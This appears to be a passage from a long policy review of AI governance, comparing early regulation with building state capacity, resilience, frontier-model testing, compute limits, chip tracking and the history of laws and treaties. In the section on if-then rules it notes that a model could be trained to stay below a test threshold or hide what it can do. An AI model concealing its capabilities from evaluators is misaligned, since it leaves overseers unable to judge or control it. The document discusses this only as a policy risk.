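- **Security:** The government would set voluntary standards to prevent the theft of model weights, because it can't control the use of a model that a foreign power has already copied.
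- **State laws:** Congress would decide on its own approach before overriding state laws on AI. In 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state regulation from a budget bill.

Winter and Bullock cite the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 as their example of premature regulation. Congress was worried about people copying music at home, so it required makers of digital audio recorders to limit repeat copying and pay royalties. People soon began copying music on personal computers, which the act did not cover, and the law became mostly obsolete.

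SB 1047, California's 2024 bill on the most powerful AI models, could have become outdated within months. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. The legislature passed it, but the governor vetoed it. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on one whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock would let an agency define which models a law covers, since an agency can update a definition faster than a legislature can.

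Leicht's *A Moving Target* describes a similar problem with the European Union's AI Act. Its drafters first concentrated on particular uses of AI, then added rules for general-purpose models based on how much computing power was used to train them. Developers then began to improve their models by having them reason for longer after training, an approach that the rules didn't fit well. These cases show how early rules can fail, but a few selected failures can't show how often they do.

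Winter and Bullock answer several objections to their strategy. One is that regulators with new powers will look for reasons to use them. They reply that elected politicians can supervise the agencies, and that most of the proposed measures collect information or improve staffing without restricting anyone. Another objection is that flexible rules give unelected officials too much influence. They admit this is a trade-off, but argue that an unprepared government might resort to something even less democratic, such as a rushed national project to build AI.

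A government could also use its new capacity to punish opponents or stay in power. Because of this risk, Winter and Bullock leave broader emergency powers off their list. They cite a dispute in which the US government appeared to use powers meant for foreign adversaries against Anthropic, over positions the company had taken in a contract negotiation. To guard against such abuse, they suggest letting officials use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. In the example above, building capacity would no longer be better than binding now if it also brought a 3% chance of an abuse that caused a loss of 100.

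People who trust markets more might leave regulation to private bodies. Winter and Bullock support a role for such bodies, but point out that a government would still have to license them, and that only a government can force an unwilling company to comply.

People who want immediate, strict limits object that the strategy allows companies to keep building dangerous systems. Winter and Bullock reply that authoritarian countries would continue the research, and that advanced AI might also prevent catastrophes. They add that a treaty banning the most advanced AI has no realistic chance in the near future, while transparency laws have already passed. Leicht argues that advocates who call AI the most dangerous technology in history and then ask only for reports may struggle to find politicians who will champion their cause.

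Capacity can also disappear. When Bullock (2026) restated the argument in July, one reader replied that the Supreme Court had just ended the Federal Trade Commission's independence from the president, which would make it harder to keep expert staff there. The 90% chance in the example applies only if the capacity a government builds today still exists when it needs it.

### Resilience instead of restriction

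In the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor support many of the same measures for different reasons. They expect AI to spread gradually, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, and consider catastrophic misalignment the most speculative risk they discuss.

Narayanan and Kapoor would object to the probability of one half in the example above. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from records of many similar accidents, but no comparable records exist for AI catastrophes, and forecasters' estimates often differ by a factor of ten or more. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the policies' assumptions are wrong.

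They mainly recommend resilience, which means acting before harm occurs so that society can limit the damage when it does. This includes protecting the free press, hiring technical experts into government, building early-warning systems and requiring developers to report accidents. These measures would help whether AI turns out to be an ordinary technology or something much more dangerous.

This approach differs most from Winter and Bullock's on open models. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to encourage open models because they spread power more widely and give more people the means to defend themselves. They acknowledge that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, so they advise caution and readiness to change course. But nobody can withdraw a model once it is public. Keeping powerful AI within a few companies could also be hard to reverse if those companies became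 strong enough to resist regulation.

*AI is not normal technology*, a critique of Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that AI's effects may be gradual at first even if AI is unlike earlier technologies. It adds that their policy conclusions may still be correct, precisely because AI is unusual. This is a point in favour of resilience, since people can support it without first agreeing about what AI will become.

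### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic said its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities, many of them critical. The company gave the model only to selected organisations so they could secure their software first. Winter and Bullock note that releasing such a model to everyone without warning would probably have been legal.

Kapoor and Narayanan do not think this justifies broad restrictions. In the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they point out that for years automated tools have found software flaws far faster than people can. Anyone could download these tools, and they became a core part of cyber defence, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems than attackers do. They also estimate that openly available models are at most months behind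 the best ones. Restrictions would therefore gain little time, and governments should use it to protect hospitals, schools and power grids.

Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have neglected resilience. It requires legislators, agencies and many private organisations to cooperate, while a president can restrict a few companies by order. A restriction that governments will enforce may therefore do more good than a better plan that they won't carry out. Governments can also combine restrictions with resilience, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could give defenders more time to prepare.

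In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further. He argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that measures to preserve options "are not enough", because Mythos Preview proved that AI had become a tool of strategic importance to nations. He had earlier favoured transparency laws because nobody knew what form the risks would take. Rigid safety requirements, he explains, could easily have taken up 95% of a company's compliance work while missing the most serious dangers, a problem Anthropic had seen in its own voluntary rules.

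Amodei modelled the next stage on the US Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground unsafe aircraft. Outside experts would have to test every AI model trained with more than a set amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a model's release only if it posed an unacceptable risk in one of these four areas. Amodei thought stronger measures might be needed later, perhaps fairly soon, but he wanted policy to deal first with the dangers already appearing.

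Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* reported that the plan went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering. It also predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of seeking strict rules to protect its dominance. That suspicion is reasonable, because a large company can afford mandatory tests more easily than a small one.

The evidence from Mythos Preview also covers fewer risks than the plan does. The vulnerabilities the model found are a good reason to test models' hacking ability, but they are much weaker evidence about biological weapons or loss of control, which Amodei thinks may soon become serious risks too.

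### When to stop waiting, and who decides

Winter and Bullock accept that preparation will no longer be enough if transformative AI is imminent and severe risks are appearing. They don't say how much evidence would be needed to conclude this, and Bullock concedes that people may disagree about when that point has been reached.

In the worked example, a government that has already paid for capacity and has a 90% chance of being able to act later should wait until it thinks the risk is at least about 83% likely to be real. If further delay would cut its chance of acting later to 40%, that threshold falls to about 45%. If the rule's benefit were 100 instead of 30, the threshold for a government with the 90% chance would be about 53%. A government may therefore need to act because it is about to lose the power to do so, even without new evidence of danger.

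Legislators could pass an if-then rule in advance, to take effect only when a stated condition is met. Winter and Bullock recommend such rules, but Leicht doubts they would work. If the condition is a precise test score, a company could train its model to stay below the threshold or to hide what it can do. If the condition is the judgement of an expert panel, companies won't know what to expect. Politicians also get little credit for a law that has no immediate effect.

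Waiting for visible harm avoids some of these problems, but Leicht warns that a new training method could make AI much more capable before its effects appear in accident reports or economic statistics. The case of Mythos Preview is partly reassuring because tests revealed a dangerous ability before the public could use it, but this depended on Anthropic looking for the ability, reporting it and choosing to limit access.

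The companies that know most about their models also have the most to lose from restrictions on them. Under Amodei's plan, a government agency or private organisations that the government licenses and inspects would test the models, and the government would hold the power to block a release. This is better than letting developers judge themselves, but only if the testers can see the most important evidence.

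Kapoor and Narayanan suggest requiring stronger justification for a measure that restricts people before harm has occurred, burdens companies that did not directly cause the harm, or bypasses the normal legislative process. Amodei's plan would do the first two. Congress could avoid the third by passing the plan as an ordinary law, which would also let legislators decide beforehand which findings justify which restrictions.

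The response can vary with the strength of the evidence. An agency can lift a three-month hold on one model if further tests find no danger, so it could reasonably impose the hold on fairly weak evidence. A permanent ban on a whole method of building AI would need much stronger evidence, because researchers might abandon the method and never learn whether the ban was a mistake.

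## How governments could lose the ability to restrain AI

A government that waits for stronger evidence before restricting AI assumes that it will still be able to do so later. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, examines how governments could lose that ability. He works at MIRI, a nonprofit that moved from safety theory to policy in 2024 and wants to halt the development of the most advanced AI. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compared four ways the world could respond to advanced AI and judged the risk of catastrophe unacceptable in all but one, in which countries build an "off switch" and eventually use it. *The Closing Window* addresses the narrower question of whether the major governments could still stop further development if they one day decided it was too dangerous. That question also matters to people who oppose a halt.

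### The regime Barnett wants to keep possible

The plan he has in mind comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits training compute, the total number of calculations a developer uses to train a model:

- Above 10^24 calculations, training would be illegal.
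- Between 10^22 and 10^24, developers would need approval and monitoring.
- Below 10^22, anyone could train a model freely.

These limits are strict. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 calculations, four times the upper limit. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to keep their chips in a monitored site. A set of 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip does 10^15 useful calculations a second, 16 of them would reach the lower limit in about a week and the upper one in about two years.

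People could keep using existing models, but governments would also restrict research into more efficient training, which would let developers do more within the limits. Each country would check on the others through inspections, supply-chain records, interviews with researchers and its own intelligence services. Scher and colleagues think these checks are essential because a country that stopped alone would soon fall behind. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months.

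### Fifteen ways to lose the option

Barnett describes 15 developments that would make such a regime harder or impossible, and rates how easily governments could reverse each one:

| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Chip owners defeat the monitoring | Governments can't find existing chips, or can't track new ones | |
| Compute limits | | Developers train across many small sites; research restrictions fail | Algorithms keep improving; new methods need far less compute |
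| Dangerous models | | | Someone trains one; someone releases one; one spreads without human help |
| Political feasibility | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspections; nobody enforces the rules | Society depends on AI; power shifts between countries, or they go to war | |

The ratings are his own judgements, and he gives no dates or probabilities. Still, the pattern is believable, because a new government can accept inspections that the last one refused, but nobody can withdraw knowledge of a better algorithm once it has spread.

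When inspectors look for hidden chips, the number they miss matters more than the share. If China has the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s, as the Institute for Progress estimates, inspectors who found 99% of them would still miss the equivalent of 46,000, enough for a very large training run. Governments that expect a ban might also stockpile chips or refuse to open military data centres to inspectors. New chips are easier to track because very few factories make them. If countries couldn't trust the monitoring at all, they could switch off their chips and let rivals check, but they would also lose the benefits of existing AI.

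Developers could also avoid the limits by linking many small sites over the internet. Governments might respond by capping the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers. Political obstacles could also grow. Businesses and armed forces will lose more from a halt as they come to rely on AI, and a war between the United States and China would probably rule out mutual inspections.

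### How quickly compute limits weaken

Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Suppose that training a certain dangerous model takes 10,000 chips today, and that the length of the training run stays the same:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Chips needed after one year | After three years | Time until 16 chips are enough |
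|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3,333 | 370 | 5.9 years |
| 10 times | 1,000 | 10 | 2.8 years |
| 60 times | 167 | Less than 1 | 1.6 years |

Governments could keep lowering the limit, but they would eventually have to monitor home computers. This is the main reason the plan restricts research.

The evidence for these rates is poor. The figure of 3 comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which used models from 2012 to 2023. The figure of 60 comes from Barnett's own institute, MIRI, whose *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked at the models of 2023–2025 that reached each level of capability with the least compute. Its author got 60 by giving some levels more weight than others, and 16 by taking the median. The author forecast 20 for the next year, with an 80% range from 2 to 200.

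Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collected published estimates and found that their error bars ranged from 1.1 to 300. Its best guess is 10, with an 80% range from 2 to 50. At 1.1, it would take 67 years for 16 chips to be enough in the example above, so the choice of estimate determines whether the problem is urgent.

Past rates of algorithmic progress may also be a bad guide to what would happen under a compute limit. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without the main improvements of recent years. Most improvements helped only a little, but the transformer helped much more, and its advantage grew with scale. It needed about 8 times less compute than the older design to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to the larger models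 of 2023, the researchers attributed 88% of the efficiency gains they could explain (measured logarithmically) to two changes whose benefits grow with scale.

If that is right, much of the measured progress came from developers using bigger clusters, so limiting compute would slow progress. Researchers with small clusters might not even find out which new ideas work well at scale. The case for restricting research would then be weaker than Barnett suggests.

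However, the experiments used at most 10^18 calculations, so the results for large models depend on a huge extrapolation. The 2024 paper had judged this kind of scale-dependent progress negligible. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that researchers may have found methods suited to large clusters simply because companies were building large clusters. Under a compute limit, researchers would have a strong reason to look for methods that work on a few chips. Epoch AI also thinks that much of the progress comes from better training data, and a compute limit would probably slow improvements in data less.

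### Old capabilities and new ones

Cheaper training helps the richest developers as well as everyone else. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects: more people can afford a given level of performance, and anyone with a fixed budget can reach a higher one. For example, training a program to classify a standard set of images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so a company that still had $1,000 to spend in 2021 could train a better one.

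Dangerous new abilities will therefore probably appear first at the few companies with the largest clusters. Governments could keep overseeing those companies long after older abilities have spread. Pilz and colleagues recommend using the time between an ability's first appearance and its spread to prepare defences.

This is reassuring if the main danger comes from whoever has the best AI, but much less so if any AI above a fixed level of ability could cause a catastrophe, for example by helping someone design a biological weapon. Governments could lose the ability to keep such a model from becoming widely available many years before they lose the ability to regulate the leading companies.

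### Why training is easier to restrain than use

A leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but only a few to run. Governments can find a huge data centre much more easily than a small cluster. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive.

Deleting a dangerous model would not solve the problem. Developers make many copies during ordinary training because they spread the model across chips and save intermediate versions. Even a developer that deleted every copy could not prove it to a rival country. Governments would then have to monitor how people use chips, including those in small clusters. If someone had already published the weights, this monitoring would probably come too late.

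If models can do AI research, people could run them on existing chips to find more efficient algorithms, which would weaken the compute limits without any large training run. Restrictions on human researchers would also achieve much less.

Barnett therefore wants governments to act before anyone trains a catastrophically dangerous model, which he defines to include models that could substantially help to develop a directly harmful one. METR's finding that AI caused most of Anthropic's recent acceleration suggests that at least one company may already have such a model. If so, governments can no longer preserve their ability to restrain AI just by limiting future training. They also need to make sure that companies keep their model weights secure, and to know how companies use their best models internally.

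### What governments could do now, and what it would cost

Barnett recommends five kinds of preparation:

- **Track chips.** Governments would look for existing stockpiles and require new chips to report their location. They would also encourage small buyers to rent computing power instead of owning chips.
- **Keep chipmaking concentrated.** Export controls would stop the necessary equipment from reaching countries unlikely to accept inspections.
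- **Develop better monitoring.** Inspectors need tools that can tell training from ordinary use and that a hostile government can't defeat. Existing tools are mostly prototypes.
- **Track capabilities.** Companies would report their models' abilities, serious incidents and hardware. Governments could add outside audits or permanent inspectors.
- **Talk to rivals.** The United States and China could begin by telling each other where their large data centres are.

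He calls the costs relatively small but doesn't estimate them. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a Georgetown University research centre, examines one part of the programme. It favours a system in which servers at known locations send signals to a chip and time its replies. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within two milliseconds means the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. CSET concludes that the system is feasible at a "non-trivial cost" and would give investigators useful leads, but has significant shortcomings and needs physical inspections to back it up.

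Renting chips also has a drawback, because universities and start-ups that can't own them depend on a few large cloud companies, which gives those companies more power.

Some of this is already happening for other reasons. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that in early December 2026, congressional leaders agreed to add three chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed. One, the Chip Security Act, would require a way to track advanced chips sent abroad. Another would tighten controls on chipmaking equipment. Nvidia also said that it would require some foreign cloud companies to use its tracking software.

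The details of the Chip Security Act may be weak. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a March version that gave officials up to a year to impose the requirement and allowed periodic audits as one way to meet it. An owner who knows when the auditors are coming can hide chips or bring missing ones back for the day.

The bills also have a different purpose from Barnett's. They are meant to keep American chips out of China, while a treaty would require each country to show the other where its own chips are. China would learn nothing about data centres in Texas from export tracking. If the bills push China further toward making its own chips, new chips will also become harder to track.

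### The danger of the monitoring itself

A government that can find every large computing cluster can use that power against critics or competitors. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic and was writing in a personal capacity, supports preparing to restrain AI but takes this danger seriously. He worries most about international schemes that put AI development under a single project or a dominant country. He also thinks the surveillance needed to rule out secret algorithmic research would be much more frightening than monitoring chips.

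Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse their plan, but argue that the present course is worse because one to ten people might end up controlling superintelligence. They also think most scientists would be unaffected, since only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the research they want to restrict. Barnett and Scher still rated the risk of a bad lock-in as medium under their own preferred plan, and its other main risks as low.

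Governments can start by tracking chips, which is less intrusive than interviewing researchers because it involves monitoring expensive equipment rather than what people are thinking about. That may be enough for a short pause. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could prevent the most dangerous AI for at least a few years by controlling compute, but that secret progress on algorithms could be fatal to a pause lasting decades.

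### When political support grows

Barnett focuses on options that disappear with time, but new ones may appear. More than half of voters in the November 2026 midterms said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice, according to an NBC exit poll cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). This suggests that politicians have more reason to act than before, although it doesn't show that voters want limits on training, since some may have been thinking about electricity bills or jobs. Monitoring technology may also improve.

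Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 90% chance that restraint is technically possible today but only a 5% chance that governments would agree to it. The chance of both is 4.5%. If the figures in five years are 45% and 40%, the chance of both rises to 18%, even though restraint is half as likely to be technically possible. If chip tracking that starts now keeps the technical chance at 70%, the chance of both is 28%. Preparation is therefore valuable even to someone who is sure that governments will refuse a halt today.

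The calculation treats the two chances as independent, and they may not be. Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* suggests that serious international cooperation may become possible only after incidents bad enough to force leaders to act. If such an incident involves a stolen or published model, it could persuade governments to act while also making restraint almost impossible. Barnett adds that nobody knows how to recognise these points of no return in advance, so he wants governments to prepare early.

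### For people who want neither a halt nor strict limits

Barnett argues that a government needs much the same tools to slow or steer AI as to stop it. If a government wants every large training run to use a certain safety technique, it has to know where those runs take place. Rival countries will also want proof that the rule applies to everyone.

Falling compute needs also weaken milder laws, including Amodei's plan for outside tests above a compute threshold. If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold in a year, a developer could match a model just above the threshold with a tenth of the compute and avoid the tests. An agency would have to be able to lower the threshold quickly, or also use measured capabilities to decide which models to test.

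Barnett acknowledges that his proposals are less useful to governments that would rely on lawsuits or on companies' own safety reports. His evidence still matters to people who favour resilience, because if old capabilities keep getting cheaper, hospitals and power companies will face attackers with today's best tools within a few years, whatever happens at the frontier. For someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely, that supports spending on defences and keeping basic records of large clusters, but it doesn't justify stopping small buyers from owning chips or telling scientists what they may study.

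## What later laws and treaties can achieve, and how long they last

Keeping the ability to restrain AI is useful only if governments later use it well. People who favour investing in democratic institutions point out that this doesn't require predicting which danger will matter most. Courts, expert regulators and working channels between rival governments could help with cyberattacks, election fraud and runaway AI research. As an invented example, suppose one of five possible dangers will turn out to be serious, but nobody knows which. A rule that halves the harm from one of them prevents 10% of the expected harm. A regulator that can cut the harm from any of them by 15% prevents more, although a rule aimed at the right danger would have prevented half.

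Democratic institutions can also correct mistakes, since voters can replace a government and courts can strike down a bad law. And they have a legitimacy that companies lack. When a company decides how its AI should discuss politics, the decision affects hundreds of millions of people who had no say in it.

Leicht, in *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, adds that once AGI is in wide use, people will see more clearly where the technology is going, and politicians will consider proposals that sound absurd today. Leicht therefore expects most superintelligence policies written now to miss the point, and thinks it is better to create the conditions for good decisions later. Leicht would involve unions and political parties early in the debate about jobs, spread access to AI so that fewer countries feel threatened by it, and help people who understand AI get government posts. The argument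 depends on a gap between AGI and superintelligence, which Leicht expects to last years. Leicht accepts that most of the argument fails if AI improves explosively.

### How quickly governments have regulated AI

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The draft banned a few uses of AI, set strict rules for risky ones such as screening job applicants, and left most others alone. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the European Parliament added duties for general-purpose models. Negotiators settled the text in December 2023, and the Act became law in August 2024. The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, 32 months after ChatGPT came out.

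The rules for risky uses were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying most of them until December 2027, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. Those rules would then take effect more than six and a half years after the first draft.

The EU AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those trained with more than 10^25 calculations. These duties took effect 20 months after the final deal on the Act. In that time, the compute needed for a given capability fell about 6-fold if it falls 3-fold a year, or about 46-fold if it falls 10-fold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess. The drafters partly anticipated this by letting the Commission change the threshold or extend the duties to a smaller model without a new law. The rest of the Act is harder to amend. The Centre for Future Generations worries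 that the Act was premature and may commit European institutions to an approach that doesn't fit how AI develops. The Act also doesn't cover defence, lost jobs or the concentration of power.

A president can act much faster. In October 2023, eleven months after ChatGPT's release, Joe Biden ordered developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training runs and safety tests. Donald Trump revoked the order less than 15 months later, on the day he returned to office in January 2025. But the institute that Biden's administration had set up to test models survived, renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. This is only one case, but it suggests that a new government may find expert staff more useful than its predecessor's instructions.

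American states have been faster than the EU, and so far their laws have survived. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe the main duties for large developers:

| Law | Signed | In force | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | September 2025 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
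| New York, RAISE Act | December 2025 | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | July 2026 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus an independent audit every year from 2028 |

California's law took effect within a year of its introduction, though legislators had already spent most of 2024 on an earlier bill that the governor vetoed. The duties in the table give officials more information about what companies are doing, but they don't let anyone stop a release, which is a large part of why legislators could pass them.

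Whether these laws are early enough depends on how soon advanced AI arrives. If the AI Futures Project is right that a superhuman AI researcher will arrive in 2027 unless someone slows development, the first Illinois audits will come too late to influence it. If the median date from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel is closer to the truth, auditors will have more than 20 years to learn their job. The laws could also be overturned before then. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and Congress could override them.

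### How long laws and constitutions last

Most laws last much longer than Biden's order did. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff studied more than 800 policies on which voters in American states had held close referendums since 1900, with results within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing. A proposal that gets 50.5% of the vote is probably about as popular as one that gets 49.5%, so later differences between the narrow winners and the narrow losers should come from the result itself.

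A century after the vote, just under 80% of the policies that narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that narrowly failed. Many of the failed policies later passed within the first few decades, and after that the gap changed little. The wash-out objection therefore looks weak for ordinary laws over a hundred years.

If a policy is 40 percentage points more likely to be in force each year after a narrow win than after a narrow loss, winning adds an average of 40 years of the policy over the first century. Funders often assume it adds about five, even though 40 points understates the gap in the early years. Freitas-Groff thinks the full figure is probably at least 100 years, but that depends on extending the trend beyond the data.

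AI laws may not be useful for as long, because the technology can make them irrelevant while they are still in force. If a rule has a 10% chance each year of becoming irrelevant, the gain falls from 40 years to about 4. At 2% a year, it falls to about 17. The risk for a rule about one training method is probably around 10%. It is closer to 2% for a duty to report serious accidents or a law that protects whistleblowers, because these could apply to almost any kind of AI.

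Freitas-Groff found that persistence was lower for policies that attracted more interest after the vote, and AI seems likely to attract a lot. In Congress, failed proposals often passed later in a weaker form. The samples for legislation were much smaller than those for state referendums but showed a similar pattern.

He thinks policies persisted because interest in the subject faded after the vote, so nobody worked to change the law. He found no evidence that people came to like a policy once they had it. A bad AI law could survive through the same lack of interest, which is a problem for anyone who values democracy's ability to correct mistakes. An expiry date would at least force legislators to reconsider the law.

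Constitutions last a much shorter time. Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton studied national constitutions since 1789 in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009) and found that about half end within 19 years. Only about a fifth last 50 years.

These findings are consistent because Freitas-Groff's policies were all in the United States, whose federal constitution has lasted since 1789. Inertia protects a law while the political system is stable. A revolution or coup removes that protection, and advanced AI might make coups easier. His results are therefore a poor guide to what would happen to an AI law if a country's political system collapsed.

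Elkins and colleagues also found that constitutions last longer when many groups take part in writing them, when they are detailed, and when they are fairly easy to amend. The last result is the most useful for AI. Opponents of a rigid constitution have little choice except to replace it, so legislators who try to make an AI law last by making it hard to change may make it more likely to be replaced.

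### What made three treaties possible after the Baruch Plan failed

A treaty needs the consent of governments that may be rivals, and acting early doesn't guarantee their consent. In June 1946, less than a year after the bombing of Hiroshima, the American envoy Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority should own or manage all dangerous nuclear activity. The authority would inspect every country and punish violations, and no government could veto the penalties. *Skynet Isn’t Sci-Fi* (2026), a commentary from George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center, blames the plan's failure on Cold War mistrust and a reluctance to act on uncertain warnings.

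Mistrust explains more of the failure to agree on international control of atomic weapons than uncertainty does. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working, while the Soviet Union wanted it to destroy them first. Either sequence would have left one side exposed for years, however clearly both understood the danger. They still had no agreement when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

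The Outer Space Treaty was easier to agree on. Governments opened it for signature in January 1967, two and a half years before the first Moon landing. It bans weapons of mass destruction in orbit and territorial claims on the Moon. Neither superpower could be sure of reaching the Moon first, so each benefited from ruling out the other's claim. They also gave up little by agreeing not to put nuclear weapons in orbit, because missiles on land and in submarines were cheaper and more accurate.

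For most of the treaty's life, few governments have had much reason to break it. In 2024, though, the United States warned that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites. Russia denied this, then vetoed a United Nations (UN) resolution that would have reaffirmed the ban. The treaty settled the questions people could see in 1967 but left later governments to argue about others, such as mining in space. The drafters said little about mining because nobody could do it, and in 2015 the US Congress gave American companies the right to own what they extract.

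By contrast, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 came after five countries had tested nuclear weapons. The two superpowers could agree because both wanted to stop other countries from getting the weapons, especially after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and China's first test in 1964. Members without nuclear weapons gave up the right to build them in return for help with civilian nuclear power and a promise of disarmament talks. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, could already inspect nuclear material, so negotiators did not have to create a new agency.

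In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Today nine do. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was signed in 1968, when five countries already had the weapons, but it apparently helped to keep many others from getting them. American promises to defend allies also helped, by reducing their need for bombs of their own. Of the other four countries that have nuclear weapons today, India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea left it.

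The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the most encouraging example of governing a technology after its harms appear. In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons, chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985. Governments signed the protocol two years later, before researchers had firmly established that the chemicals caused the hole. Few companies made chlorofluorocarbons, and the largest, DuPont, had begun to support international limits and look for substitutes.

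The first version of the Montreal Protocol required rich countries to cut CFC production only by half by the end of the century. In 1990 members agreed to end production by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. They could do this quickly because a two-thirds majority can tighten limits on chemicals already covered, and the change then binds every member without further ratification. The protocol also restricts trade in these chemicals with countries that haven't joined, which gives them a reason to join.

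Very few companies make the most advanced AI chips, and a similar concentration helped with these chemicals. But nobody has a safe substitute that does everything a powerful AI can do, and governments see AI, unlike refrigerants, as a source of military strength. Checking compliance would also be harder. The Centre for Future Generations notes that satellites can find a large data centre but can't show what its computers are doing, so inspectors would need tools such as chip tracking.

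The position of the two leading countries in 2026 partly resembles those of 1946 and 1967. As in 1946, the United States is ahead and might not want to give up its lead first. But by one estimate the lead is only about half a year, so, as in 1967, neither country can be certain of winning. That uncertainty could disappear suddenly if one of them used AI to speed up its own research.

Agreements between rivals can also lapse. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026. The GW Regulatory Studies Center points out that this left the two countries without a binding arms control agreement for the first time in over 50 years, even though both understand the danger. The treaty had already used the single extension its text allowed, so renewing it would have required a new agreement during the war in Ukraine. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also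 had a fixed term, originally 25 years, but its members extended it indefinitely in 1995.

### Why crises favour prepared proposals

The political scientist John Kingdon explained in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) why a proposal can stall for years and then pass in weeks. Public attention to problems rises and falls. Specialists work on solutions, often long before anyone asks for them. Elections and shifts in the public mood change the politics. When a pressing problem, an available solution and a favourable political moment coincide, a policy window opens. It usually closes soon, because people turn to something else or feel they have already responded.

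Writing a workable law often takes longer than the chance to pass one lasts, so politicians choose from existing proposals. Senator Estes Kefauver had worked for almost three years on a bill to regulate drug companies, and in 1962 it was in trouble. Then Americans learned that the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe, and Congress passed the bill unanimously within months. Its most important new rule required companies to prove that a drug works, although the problem with thalidomide was its safety.

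Governments have often acted only after such a shock. In 1988 the Morris worm, a student's self-copying program, halted about 10% of the early internet in under a day. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center, nobody had a plan or an emergency team, and the attack led to the first computer emergency response team. China criminalised the creation of gene-edited babies only after a scientist announced the first births in 2018, even though researchers already agreed that nobody should try it.

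A rough calculation shows how much preparation might help. If each year brings a 20% chance of a crisis that opens a window for legislation, the chance of at least one within five years is 67%. A law that is ready might have a 50% chance of passing in the first such window, compared with 10% for one that still has to be written. The overall chances are then 34% and 7%. Preparation mostly costs the salaries of a few lawyers and technical experts, so it can be very good value even for people who expect nothing to pass soon.

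But a policy window helps whoever has a proposal ready, including people with bad ideas. Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The act greatly expanded surveillance, and officials had sought some of its powers for years. Leicht expects the politics of AGI to be especially volatile, with mass unemployment among white-collar workers and countries that fear falling behind. Legislators may face so many alarms at once that they can't tell which ones matter. Anyone who prepares an AI law for a crisis should therefore ask critics to look for its faults beforehand.

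### Whether AI weakens the institutions that would govern it

The case for governing AI later depends on courts, agencies and the press being at least as capable in ten years as they are now. In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, Hartzog and Silbey (2025) argue that current AI systems are a "death sentence" for such institutions. They define an institution as the shared norms and rules of a field such as law or medicine, which particular courts or hospitals put into practice.

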